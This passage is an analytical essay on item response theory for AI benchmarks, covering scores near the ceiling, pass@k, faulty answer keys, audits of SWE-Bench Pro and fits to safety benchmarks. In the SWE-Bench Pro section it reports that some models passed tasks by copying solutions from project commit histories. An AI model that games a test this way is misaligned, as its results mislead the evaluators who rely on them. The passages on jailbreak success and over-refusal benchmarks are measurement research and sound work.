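Under the Rasch model, improvement cannot be confined in this way, because greater ability raises the chance of passing every item. A system that moves from ability 1 to ability 2 on Test B gains 1.1 points even though no item has a difficulty near its ability. With 100 items, a gain that small is usually indistinguishable from noise, but running the test many times would reveal it. How serious gaps in item difficulty are therefore depends on whether AI systems improve at every difficulty together.

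The spread of difficulty does not change the expected order of systems if a single ability explains their results, more able systems are more likely to answer each item correctly, and every system takes the same items. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, confirmed this in a simulation of language models that all took the same eight tasks, where plain averages ranked the models perfectly. In a simulation of security products, where a third of the results were missing and one weak product faced only easy attacks, the correlation between the ranking by averages and the true ranking fell to 0.81. The two-parameter model recovered the true order, but this was an easy test because Kang generated the data from the same model. Among real systems, one may be better on easy items and another on hard ones. Sun and colleagues point out that the mix of difficulties can then decide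 which scores higher.

### An approximation for bell-shaped spreads

If difficulties follow a normal distribution, a simple formula converts scores into abilities. Linacre, in *PROX for Polytomous Data*, credits the method, known as PROX, to work by Cohen in 1979. Wright and Stone (1999), in *Parameter Estimation*, give the formula for r right answers out of L:

ability = H + X ln(r/(L − r)), where X = √(1 + ω²/2.89).

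H is the average difficulty and ω is the standard deviation of the difficulties. The factor X comes from approximating the logistic curve with a cumulative normal curve that has a standard deviation of 1.7, and so a variance of 2.89. Averaging that curve over normally distributed difficulties adds their variance, ω², to the 2.89, which stretches the curve by a factor of X.

If all questions are equally difficult, the gap in ability between scores of 95% and 99% is 1.65 logits. If question difficulty has a standard deviation of 1 logit, the gap grows by a factor of 1.16, to 1.92 logits. With a standard deviation of 2 logits, the factor is 1.54 and the gap is 2.55 logits. The standard error of the ability estimate grows by the same factor as the gap.

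The approximation is least reliable in the tails, where scores near the ceiling lie. For a long test with normally distributed difficulties and a standard deviation of 2, averaging the logistic curves exactly gives a gap of 1.98 logits between 95% and 99%, while the approximation gives 2.55. The approximation overstates the gap because a logistic curve approaches its limit more slowly than a normal curve. Once a system's ability is far above the difficulty of almost all the items, each extra logit divides its failure rate by about 2.72, just as it would if the items were equally difficult.

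A larger problem arises if the difficulties are not bell-shaped. Test B has a standard deviation of 2.4, for which the formula gives a gap of 1.3 logits between 90% and 95%, but the true gap is 2.9. Between 95% and 99%, the formula overestimates the gap, giving 2.9 when the true value is 2.2. A benchmark's average difficulty and standard deviation are therefore not enough to interpret its top scores, because a few very hard items can matter more than either.

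### Repeated attempts at the same items

The spread of difficulty has a similar effect when a system gets several attempts at each item. Researchers often report pass@k, the expected share of items that a system solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at an item succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The expected share of items left unsolved is the average of this probability over the benchmark's items.

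Suppose a system scores 50% on each of two benchmarks with one attempt per item. On the first, it has a 50% chance on every item, so it needs seven attempts per item to exceed 99%. On the second, its chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the items. The average failure rate after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), and reaching 99% takes 99 attempts. The system soon solves the easier items, so the remaining failures are increasingly on items where its chance of success is tiny.

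Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used the spread of question difficulty to explain a puzzle in data on math problems and on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, k. Across whole benchmarks, however, the negative logarithm of the success rate often fell only as a power law, k^(−α). Near the ceiling, this negative logarithm almost equals the failure rate.

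Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent α arises when the density of items with success probability p is proportional to p^(α−1) near zero. Under mild conditions, it arises only in that case. One model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, did not follow a power law in the jailbreak data. Every harmful prompt succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of very resistant prompts to slow the rise in the average success rate.

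*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu et al., 2026) connects these curves to item difficulty by replacing each p with the item response formula. With a = 1, an item far above a system's ability has a success probability of about e^(θ−b). A power law with exponent α then means that the share of items harder than a given level falls by a factor of e^α with each logit of difficulty. Results after many attempts therefore depend on the hard end of the difficulty distribution, much as single-attempt scores above 95% do.

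A small number of attempts per item gives little information about that end of the distribution. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) show that when items are drawn at random from a large pool and each is attempted n times, the number of successes per item determines only the first n moments of the distribution of the success probability p (the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ). These moments are enough to calculate pass@k for k up to n, but generally not for larger k. Adding more items makes the estimates of these moments more precise but doesn't determine any higher ones.

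Singh and Singh used public data with 10,000 attempts per problem to calculate what an evaluator would learn from only 16, for four combinations of a model and a benchmark. Even with unlimited problems, the 16-attempt results were compatible with a range of failure rates at 1,000 attempts. The highest rate in the range was 1.5 times the lowest for one combination and more than 2,600 times the lowest for another.

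Sometimes the range is much narrower. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, 64 attempts per problem determined the failure rate at 1,000 attempts almost exactly. All the remaining failures came from a single problem with a success rate of 0.13%, while the rate for every other problem was above 20%.

Evaluators can extrapolate further by assuming a shape for the distribution of success probabilities. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a beta distribution and concentrates attempts on the problems that seem hardest, because knowing whether a problem has a 25% or 75% chance of success barely helps predict pass@k at high k. Singh and Singh accept that such methods can be useful but point out that the forecast still depends on the assumed shape. Sampling hard problems more often does not remove that dependence.

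## What if some questions are faulty or systems slip?

The calculations so far assume that a sufficiently able system passes every item. This is false if an answer key is wrong, or if systems sometimes make careless mistakes on easy questions. The four-parameter model allows for both with an upper asymptote, d, which is the highest chance of passing an item that any ability can bring:

P(right) = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

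Setting d = 1 gives the three-parameter model. *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model* (Barton and Lord, 1981) compared it with the four-parameter model on four sets of student data. The extra parameter improved the fit in only two of them, and the students' estimated abilities hardly changed. *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* (Jian, Dai and Deng, 2021) reports that Barton and Lord tried caps of 0.99 and 0.98, and that research on the four-parameter model stagnated for a quarter of a century after their negative result.

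The cap d changes ability estimates much more near the ceiling. If all items are equally difficult, with discrimination a = 1 and no guessing, a system that scores s (as a proportion) has an ability ln(s/(d − s)) logits above the items' difficulty. Lowering d from 1 to 0.98 raises the estimate by 0.07 logits for a score of 70%, but by 0.51 logits for 95%.

### Three faulty items in a hundred

Suppose 3 of 100 equally difficult items have wrong answer keys, so the grader marks every system wrong on them. System A scores 95%, so it passed 95 of the 97 sound items, or 97.9%. Its ability is therefore 3.9 logits above the items' difficulty, not the 2.9 calculated from its raw score.

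| Faulty items | Ability at a score of 95% (logits) | Gap between 94% and 96% (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 3.17 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 3.46 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 3.86 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 4.55 | Infinite |
| 5 | Infinite | 96% is impossible |

With five faulty items, 95% is a perfect score and sets only a lower bound on ability.

Near the ceiling, the assumed number of faulty items can affect the ability estimate more than the data do. If all 100 items are sound, the 95% interval for A's ability runs from 2.1 to 3.8 logits, and assuming that three are faulty moves the estimate just outside it. A longer test would not help. If 3% of 1,000 items were faulty and an evaluator overlooked this, the calculated standard error would be 0.15 logits, but the estimate would still be 0.92 logits too low.

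Random slips reduce precision more than faulty items that an evaluator can identify and remove. If every item has a cap of 0.97 because systems slip 3% of the time, the estimate for A is again 3.9 logits. The information from n such items is

I(θ) = n·s(1 − s/d)²/(1 − s),

where s is now the expected score. This gives a standard error of 1.1 logits, compared with 0.71 for the 97 sound items alone, because the evaluator doesn't know which of A's five failures were slips. For systems well above the items' difficulty, the information also falls faster with ability, by a factor of about 7.4 per logit instead of 2.72.

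### Telling faults, slips and inability apart

A system can miss its last few points because of faulty answer keys or tests, random slips, or real inability. Correcting a key changes the results of every system that took the item. Slip rates vary by system and may be lower in a system's successor, so a cap set for each item can't represent them.

The difficulty of the failed items helps distinguish slips from a lack of ability. Failures from a lack of ability should cluster on the hardest items. Under the Rasch model, a system of ability 4 fails an item of difficulty −4 only 0.03% of the time. If systems slip on 1% of items, a failure on that item is about 30 times as likely to be a slip as a lack of ability.

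The four-parameter model uses this clue when it estimates ability. Jian and colleagues give an example with ten items whose difficulties range from −4 to 4. Under the two-parameter model, missing any one of the five easier items lowers the ability estimate by 0.82 logits. Under the four-parameter model, with a cap of 0.95 and a guessing floor of 0.2, missing the easiest item lowers the estimate by only 0.06 logits, while missing an item of difficulty 0 lowers it by 0.75. The research group METR has fitted a similar reliability ceiling to its estimates of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

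Results on similar questions can also help show whether a wrong answer was a slip. *Carelessness Detection using Performance Factor Analysis* (2025) describes a method for estimating the chance that a student's wrong answer was careless. That chance is higher if the student seemed to know the skill beforehand and answered the next two questions on it correctly. With AI systems, an evaluator can also repeat the same question, since a system that slipped will usually answer correctly on another try.

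Repeating a question doesn't distinguish a wrong answer key from real inability, because both produce consistent failures. If strong systems from different developers all give the same "wrong" answer, the key is suspect. But the systems may share a misconception, so somebody still has to check the question, the key and the grading.

### Audits of coding benchmarks

On many coding benchmarks, a system passes a task if its code passes hidden tests, so a faulty test distorts scores just as a wrong answer key does. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. The auditors found material faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Because they chose tasks that a model tended to fail, they were more likely to find faults that lower scores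 than faults that raise them, such as tests that accept an incomplete solution.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but retracted that advice in July 2026 after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, an automated filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and inspecting the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

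Some tests enforced details that the prompt never specified, and some prompts left out requirements or described the wrong behavior. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task in which the prompt specifies one space but the hidden test requires two. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass.

If no system could pass a broken task, scores on SWE-Bench Pro would stop at about 70%. The best system had already reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agent review classed as broken, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers classed as broken.

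Tests that check too little can't explain all of these passes. The agent review found this to be the main fault in about 30 tasks, and the engineers found it to be the main fault in 69. Systems must therefore have passed some tasks with other faults, perhaps because they guessed an unstated requirement or had seen the solution. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

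A noise ceiling of 70% is therefore not a true upper asymptote, and dividing 80.3% by it would give an impossible pass rate of 115%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that passes 587 tasks could have solved between 72% and 100% of the sound ones. The lower figure assumes that it passed every broken task. If the sound tasks are equally difficult, the system's ability is at least 0.9 logits above their difficulty, with no upper bound.

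An independent audit of the whole benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable. That is roughly consistent with OpenAI's results, which fall to 23–25% without the tasks whose main fault was a test that checks too little.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score is useful only if the auditors also examined tasks that systems passed, because removing faulty tasks only from the failures raises the score.

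### Finding suspect items from the answers

Checking thousands of questions by hand is slow, so researchers use the pattern of answers to decide which to check first. Suppose a four-option question has a wrong answer key. Weak systems guess, so they match the key about a quarter of the time, while strong systems choose the true answer and almost never match it. If wrong choices are spread evenly over the other options, a system 3 logits below the question's difficulty matches the key 24% of the time, and one 3 logits above it matches 1% of the time. The four-parameter model describes this falling curve with c = 0.25 and d = 0.

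On sound items, the chance of passing rises with ability. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) show in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that, under the Rasch model, this means results on two sound items can't be negatively correlated across systems, apart from sampling noise. They ranked the items in nine benchmarks by their average correlation with the other items, and experts checked the 50 most suspicious in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the checked items had real flaws.

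Many of the faults were in the grading. On one GSM8K math question, the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid, 28 of them because of grading, so checking only the answer key would have missed most of these faults. Truong and colleagues also cite an earlier revision of GSM8K that moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

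Other statistics use the same pattern. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, measure how well a rising function of the result on one item predicts the result on another. On three AI benchmarks, their statistic ranked a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a good one 86–91% of the time, compared with 71–87% for the discrimination parameter of the two-parameter model. It doesn't distinguish between a wrong answer key, bad grading, ambiguity and a question that tests the wrong skill.

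In the largest of these studies, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) applied the four-parameter model directly to answers they collected from 114 models on seven benchmarks. They estimated the models' abilities from items that mostly agreed with the overall ranking. They then held those abilities fixed and fitted each of 19,164 items twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. They flagged an item if d = 0 fitted better, because this suggested that more able models were less likely to give the official answer.

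This procedure flagged 874 items, of which 81% were mislabeled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those that were a matter of taste, 95% were mislabeled. Counting how often the ten strongest models missed an item did almost as well, at 91.5%.

These percentages depend on GPT-5.4, which judged the labels after reading other strong models' arguments. The method itself detects disagreement by strong models, so the check is not fully independent. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models left the ranking of items almost unchanged, but the remaining models could still share its errors.

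Flagged items can also show that a score is too high. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to rate answers, matched 78% of the suspect labels on benchmarks of human preferences, while similar models matched 38%. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them.

### Faults that the statistics miss, and sound items that look faulty

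Correlations cannot detect an item that every system fails, such as the three in the example above, because its results don't vary. Land and Bikel found 27 items on which every general-purpose model's answer differed from the official one, and they had to leave these out of the fit and inspect them by hand. A search for low discrimination can also miss poorly written questions. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that multiple-choice questions with several writing flaws tended to have higher discrimination than other questions.

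A hard but sound question can look mislabeled if one of its wrong options is tempting. On a four-option question, weak systems guess and pass 25% of the time. Somewhat stronger systems know enough to fall for the tempting option, so their pass rate might drop to 10%. Only systems that see why that option is wrong might reach 90%. If few or none of the systems tested are that strong, the data show mainly the drop from 25% to 10%, which a wrong answer key would also produce.

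Land and Bikel think this happened on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their method flagged six of 165 questions, although two independent experts had answered each one correctly. Land and Bikel treated all six as sound without resolving the scientific disputes, so some may be faulty.

The same shortage of strong systems makes it hard to estimate the upper asymptote itself. According to another help page for the Rasch program, Winsteps' *ASYMPTOTE= item upper and lower asymptotes = No*, such estimates may be poor where data are sparse, and many analysts choose a value instead.

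Faulty questions can be detected more reliably with a larger and more varied panel of systems. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. When Land and Bikel cut their panel from 114 models to 29, precision among the 100 most suspicious questions fell from 98% to 90%, and with seven models it was 71%. But even a large panel cannot show that a question is sound if none of its systems can answer it. Deleting flagged questions without expert review could therefore remove the hard, sound questions that separate the best systems.

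## What do question-level data from real AI benchmarks show?

Most studies that fit item response models to real AI benchmarks find that the questions give little information about the strongest systems. Most also use far fewer systems than questions, which makes their estimates less reliable.

### Where benchmarks still carry information

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted the four-parameter model to 12 language models' answers to 41,871 items from 11 well-known benchmarks. They trained two neural networks together to predict the answers. One network estimates each language model's ability, and the other estimates each item's difficulty, discrimination, guessing floor and upper asymptote.

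Headroom is an item's capacity to measure further improvement, estimated by the slope of the item's curve at the ability of the strongest model. Headroom was low on most benchmarks and lowest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Two science benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA, had the most. But even the harder benchmarks contained many items of moderate difficulty, some rated as low as 1 on a scale where the best models' ability was above 3.

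Of the 11 benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K had the highest and second-highest average discrimination, but they ranked tenth and last for information. GPQA Diamond had the lowest average discrimination and gave the most information. Most of these models were probably far above the difficulty of the math problems, and at that distance the steep curves of highly discriminating questions give very little information.

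Selecting the most informative items changed the ranking of the strong models. Zhou and colleagues compared benchmark rankings with a ranking based on human votes, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.24 for the full set of items and 0.90 for the 1,000 most informative. These values are consistent with a comparison of seven models, in which the smaller set would have put 20 of the 21 pairs in the voters' order and the full set only 13. The improvement is large, but seven models is a very small sample.

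A benchmark with low scores can also give little information about the strongest systems. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 29 language models on 428 of its text-only multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy was 17%, but information peaked at an ability of −0.35 and dropped substantially above 0, where the strongest models were.

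Sharma and colleagues had removed another 85 questions because all 29 models failed them. Those questions could distinguish between stronger models, so the exam may measure high abilities better than the fitted curve suggests.

Models can also score near the ceiling on safety benchmarks. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to six such benchmarks, counting a safe response as a pass. On 1,000 human-written attacks from the Anthropic Red Team dataset, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that ability estimates can distinguish models whose scores are bunched at the top.

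The wide range doesn't establish this on its own. On every benchmark, models ranked almost the same by estimated ability as by score, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97, so the fit mostly stretched out the top of the same ranking, as converting scores to logits would. The top of the range also depends on very few answers, since a score of 99.9% on 1,000 items means one failure. If the items were equally difficult with a = 1, the standard error would be 1 logit, and one more failure would lower the estimate by 0.7 logits.

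No model scored above 95% on any of the three benchmarks with the most items. One of them was the biology part of WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The standard deviation of its items' discriminations (how well each item separates stronger models from weaker ones) was 97% of their mean, so a few items account for most of the separation between models. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 prompts, the figure was 46%, so the items contribute more equally.

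### Several abilities in one score

Each of these fits assumes that a single ability explains all the answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, whose authors include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tests this assumption across its eight benchmarks. The researchers fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each language model eight ability estimates. They then looked for fewer factors that could reproduce the correlations between those estimates across 134 models.

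One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The researchers call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness (correlation 0.01), while contextual harm and strictness were moderately correlated (0.65). There is strong evidence against a single factor but weaker evidence for three. When the researchers fitted all the items at once, one standard criterion favored two factors, and they acknowledge they cannot cleanly decide between two and three.

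The results also violate the assumption that greater ability raises the chance of passing every item. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had correlations of about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. These opposing effects partly cancel in a plain average of the eight benchmarks. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging raised the correlation between the ranking based on 25 random items and the ranking based on all items from 0.65 to 0.82.

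Items within one benchmark can measure different abilities as well. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), estimates two abilities for each model and how strongly each question depends on them. It uses 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Ai2 did not specify the two abilities, but they turned out to correspond to safety and general reasoning. BBQ, a test of social stereotyping that usually counts as a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety.

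WildJailbreak, another safety benchmark, contains 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that test whether a model refuses too often. Ai2 found that results on the harmful prompts depend more on safety, and results on the harmless ones more on general reasoning. This difference matters most near the ceiling, because two models that handle all the harmful prompts correctly both score at least 89% and can differ only on the harmless ones. An evaluator who assumed that the benchmark measures a single ability would mistake a difference in reasoning for a difference in safety.

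Sharma and colleagues found only one general factor on Humanity's Last Exam, but their main statistic could hardly have shown anything else. They fitted a model that assumes a single ability, then used its item discriminations to calculate the share of variance due to a general factor, which came to 99.8%. The formula has no term for a second ability, and with 428 items it gives 98% even if each item's correlation with the general factor is just 0.3.

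Their comparison of subjects is better evidence. Ability estimates from each of the four largest subjects correlated with the overall estimate at 0.81 to 0.87, although these correlations are raised by the fact that each subject's questions also count toward the overall estimate. Once the general factor was removed, questions from the same subject were no more closely related than questions from different subjects.

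### Few, related and clustered systems

| Study | Systems | Items | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 12 | 41,871 | Four-parameter |
| Sharma and colleagues | 29 | 428 | Two-parameter |
| Spagliardi and colleagues | 29–82 per benchmark | 100–11,435 per benchmark | Two-parameter |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | Up to 192 | 5,067 after exclusions | Two-parameter |
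| Ai2 | 100 | Over 34,000 | Two abilities per system |

Zhou and colleagues estimated four parameters for each item from at most 12 right-or-wrong answers. Twelve answers can form only 4,096 patterns, so many of the 41,871 items must have had identical results and are indistinguishable in the data.

This casts doubt on their diagnosis of faulty items. They interpret unusually high guessing floors as a sign of contamination, meaning that models saw the questions or answers during training. But an item that even the weakest models can solve would also show a high floor. They attribute low upper asymptotes on TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond to badly designed questions, but these estimates could also be low because an item is too hard for most of the 12 models.

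Even the largest of these panels was too small to estimate an upper asymptote for each item. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* compares the one- to four-parameter models on each benchmark using AIC and BIC, two measures of fit that penalize extra parameters. Adding a guessing floor improved AIC on only one benchmark, and adding an upper asymptote never helped. On several benchmarks, the four-parameter model fit worse than the three-parameter model. The software must have missed the best four-parameter solution in these cases, because the two models are identical when the upper asymptote, d, is set to 1.

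The comparison didn't fully settle whether each item needs its own discrimination parameter either. Significance tests and AIC favored the two-parameter model on all eight benchmarks, but BIC, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily, favored the Rasch model on seven. The researchers chose the two-parameter model because the estimated discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark.

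Those discrimination estimates were unstable at first. The researchers split the language models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and re-estimated their discrimination in the other. On average, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors that pull extreme estimates toward typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

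An evaluator who picks the items with the highest estimates will therefore pick many whose estimates are too high by chance. This may explain a surprising result on SafetyBench, where Spagliardi and colleagues calibrated 11,435 items with only 19 models. They ranked ten other models using about 3,000 of the items. This ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the full-score ranking when they chose the items at random, but only 0.82 when they chose them by information with the adaptive method of Hofmann and colleagues.

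Difficulty seems easier to estimate than discrimination. Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties from 12 models, then repeated the fit 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. The average correlation between difficulty estimates was at least 0.97 on every benchmark. But every repeat used 11 of the same 12 models, so this does not show that a different or stronger set of models would give similar difficulties.

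A panel can also provide less independent evidence than you would expect from the number of models in it, because related models may share training data and mistakes. Of the 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 36 came from Alibaba, and two catalog entries appeared to be the same model. The difficulty estimates also depend on which models are included, and the conference tutorial *Item Response Theory for NLP* warns that the "population" of AI systems is often too volatile or arbitrary a notion.

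Discrimination is also hard to estimate when a panel contains only very weak and very strong models. If all the strong models pass an item and all the weak ones fail it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination has no upper limit. Such an item doesn't distinguish between models within either group. When Zhou and colleagues selected the 1,000 items with the highest discrimination, the strong models' scores were almost identical.

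Simulations can show how much these problems matter, because the researcher knows the true abilities and difficulties. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, took item parameters and distributions of ability from six widely used language-model benchmarks. They then simulated answers under three item response models, in 18,000 conditions in total, and compared four estimation tools:

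- marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over an assumed distribution of ability
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters
- variational inference, which replaces the exact distribution of plausible parameters with a simpler one
- a neural estimator of the kind that Zhou and colleagues used

Classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable tools could handle the size, but their rankings and item estimates could be unreliable if there were few models or if abilities were not normally distributed. Both conditions are a concern for Zhou and colleagues' panel of 12, to which they deliberately added four weaker models. The simulated answers also followed an item response model, so the tools could make further errors on real data that break its assumptions.

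### Uncertain difficulties and apparent saturation

With so few models, an item can look uninformative because its estimated difficulty is wrong. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, examined this using 29,309 of the items in Zhou and colleagues' data. The method puts a bell-shaped distribution of plausible values around each estimated ability and difficulty and holds the other item parameters fixed. It then averages each item's information over the plausible difficulties instead of using only the best estimate.

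The table shows the share of items with almost no information (less than 0.0001) at three points in the models' range of ability.

| Ability | Using the best estimate of difficulty | Averaging over plausible difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest model | 70.2% | 9.3% |
| Median | 44.4% | 0.0% |
| Strongest model | 88.0% | 6.5% |

The figures change so much because even a small chance that an item's difficulty is close to a model's ability can greatly raise the item's average information. For example, an item with a = 1 and an estimated difficulty 10 logits below a model's ability has information of about 0.00005. If there is a 1% chance that its difficulty equals the model's ability, where the information is 0.25, the average rises to about 0.0025, more than 50 times as much. The item is still 99% likely to be useless for this model. Averaging therefore shows that saturation is less certain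 than the best estimates suggest, but it does not show that most of these items can separate the strongest models.

The averages also depend on how wide the distributions of plausible values are, and these distributions may be too wide. Mandujano Reyes could separate only two of the 66 pairs of models with more than 95% probability, even though the models ranged from the small Gemma-2B to the very large DeepSeek-V3. With 29,309 items, the standard error of a model's score is at most 0.3 percentage points, so even a two-point difference between two models would be nearly five times the standard error of that difference. Mandujano Reyes checked that the predicted chances of passing were close to the actual pass rates on withheld answers, but this only indirectly tests whether the ability intervals have the right width.

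*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by contrast, estimates that a 40-item test can distinguish 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one of its eight benchmarks. Having eight chances to find a difference makes this easier, but the results still differ greatly.

Averaging also changed which items looked best. At some abilities, the two ways of calculating information ranked the items in partly opposite orders (a correlation of −0.40 in one case). When Mandujano Reyes used the selected items to reproduce the ranking from the full set, averaging did better in eight of ten comparisons, but neither method reliably beat random selection. This test favors random selection because a random sample tends to resemble the full set. Zhou and colleagues instead tested their selection against human votes.

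### Answers that depend on more than ability

Item response models rely on the assumption that answers are independent once ability is fixed. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI systems systematically violate this assumption, because their results shift with the wording of a question, the system prompt, and settings such as the amount of randomness in the output. They add a term to the Rasch model to represent the wording:

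result = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b))) + s(x) + random error,

where s(x) is the shift in the chance of passing that the wording x causes. Jo and Wilson assume that these shifts average out over all natural wordings of a question. A benchmark usually contains only one wording, however, so the shift becomes mixed up with the item's difficulty or the system's ability. Repeating the question in the same words does not remove it.

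Contamination also raises scores without raising ability. Suppose a system has memorized the answers to 80 of 100 equally difficult items and has a 50% chance on each of the others. Its expected score is 90%, which corresponds to an ability 2.2 logits above the items' difficulty, although its real ability is equal to that difficulty. If later systems have all memorized the same items, those items are easier for them than for the systems used to calibrate the test. A scale that keeps the old difficulties will then show the memorization as a gain in ability.

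The system and the grading can be unstable too. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, researchers collected answers from the same online models more than once. The typical model's marks changed on 2.8% of items on Do-Not-Answer and on 25% of items on TruthfulQA, where the grading software measures how similar an answer is to reference answers. For one model, 33.6% of TruthfulQA marks changed within two months, far more than repeated runs would explain, so the provider had probably changed something without changing the model's name. Even a 2.8% rate matters near the ceiling, because a model that scores 97% fails only 3% of items.

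### Ability or accuracy?

Even if the fit is good, ability and accuracy are different quantities. Jo and Wilson point out that reporting plain accuracy already assumes that capability is a system's average performance on the questions. Item response theory instead treats capability as an ability inferred from the pattern of answers, so two systems with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if the questions they fail differ in discrimination.

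The difference can be large near the ceiling. Suppose a test has 100 items, all of difficulty 0. Half have a discrimination of 2 and the other half 0.5. The table gives the maximum-likelihood ability estimates for three systems under the two-parameter model.

| Failures | Score | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Three items with a = 2 | 97% | 2.6 |
| Two items with a = 2 | 98% | 3.4 |
| Three items with a = 0.5 | 97% | 5.5 |

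The third system has the highest estimated ability, even though the second has a higher score. An able system should almost never fail an item with a steep curve, so each such failure lowers the estimate a lot. If the steepness of the curves is poorly estimated, the third system's lead could be an artifact.

In the published fits, the rankings by ability and by accuracy usually agree fairly well. Their rank correlation was at least 0.97 for Spagliardi and colleagues and 0.86 for Sharma and colleagues. Jo and Wilson consider neither theory strictly better and ask evaluators to state which one they are using. Accuracy is the natural choice if the questions are a fair sample of the work a system will do. Ability is more useful if the questions are meant to reveal something that also affects performance on other tasks.

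Researchers can test that second use by checking whether ability estimates predict results on other tasks, a property psychometricians call predictive validity. For this purpose, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, built WILD, a dataset of 65 language models' answers to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. In each of 20 random splits, they fitted the item parameters on 55 of the models and tested the predictions on the other ten. Their statistical model gives each system one general ability and several more specific ones. A multidimensional version of the Epoch Capabilities Index also allows for more than one ability.

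From a new model's answers to only 16 well-chosen items, the method predicted the model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. With 128 items, the error fell below 6 points. The method did better than simple baselines and a fit that assumed a single ability. Ability estimates can therefore help predict how a system will score on tasks it has not attempted, even if the assumptions behind them are only roughly true.

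Ai2's two-ability statistical model correctly predicted 79% of withheld answers to individual questions, compared with 70% for a method that used only each AI model's average benchmark score. But when Ai2 ranked the AI models by their predicted performance on random withheld questions, the average score did slightly better.

The WILD result also does not show how well such predictions work for frontier systems. The 112 tasks were new to the ten test models, but the other 55 models had already answered them, so Krumdick and colleagues knew how difficult the items were. They also split the models at random instead of by date or strength, and left reasoning models out of the main analysis. Prediction is harder for a system stronger than every model in the panel, because the other models' answers barely determine the difficulty of the few items it fails.

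## Can harder benchmarks be joined to saturated ones on one scale?

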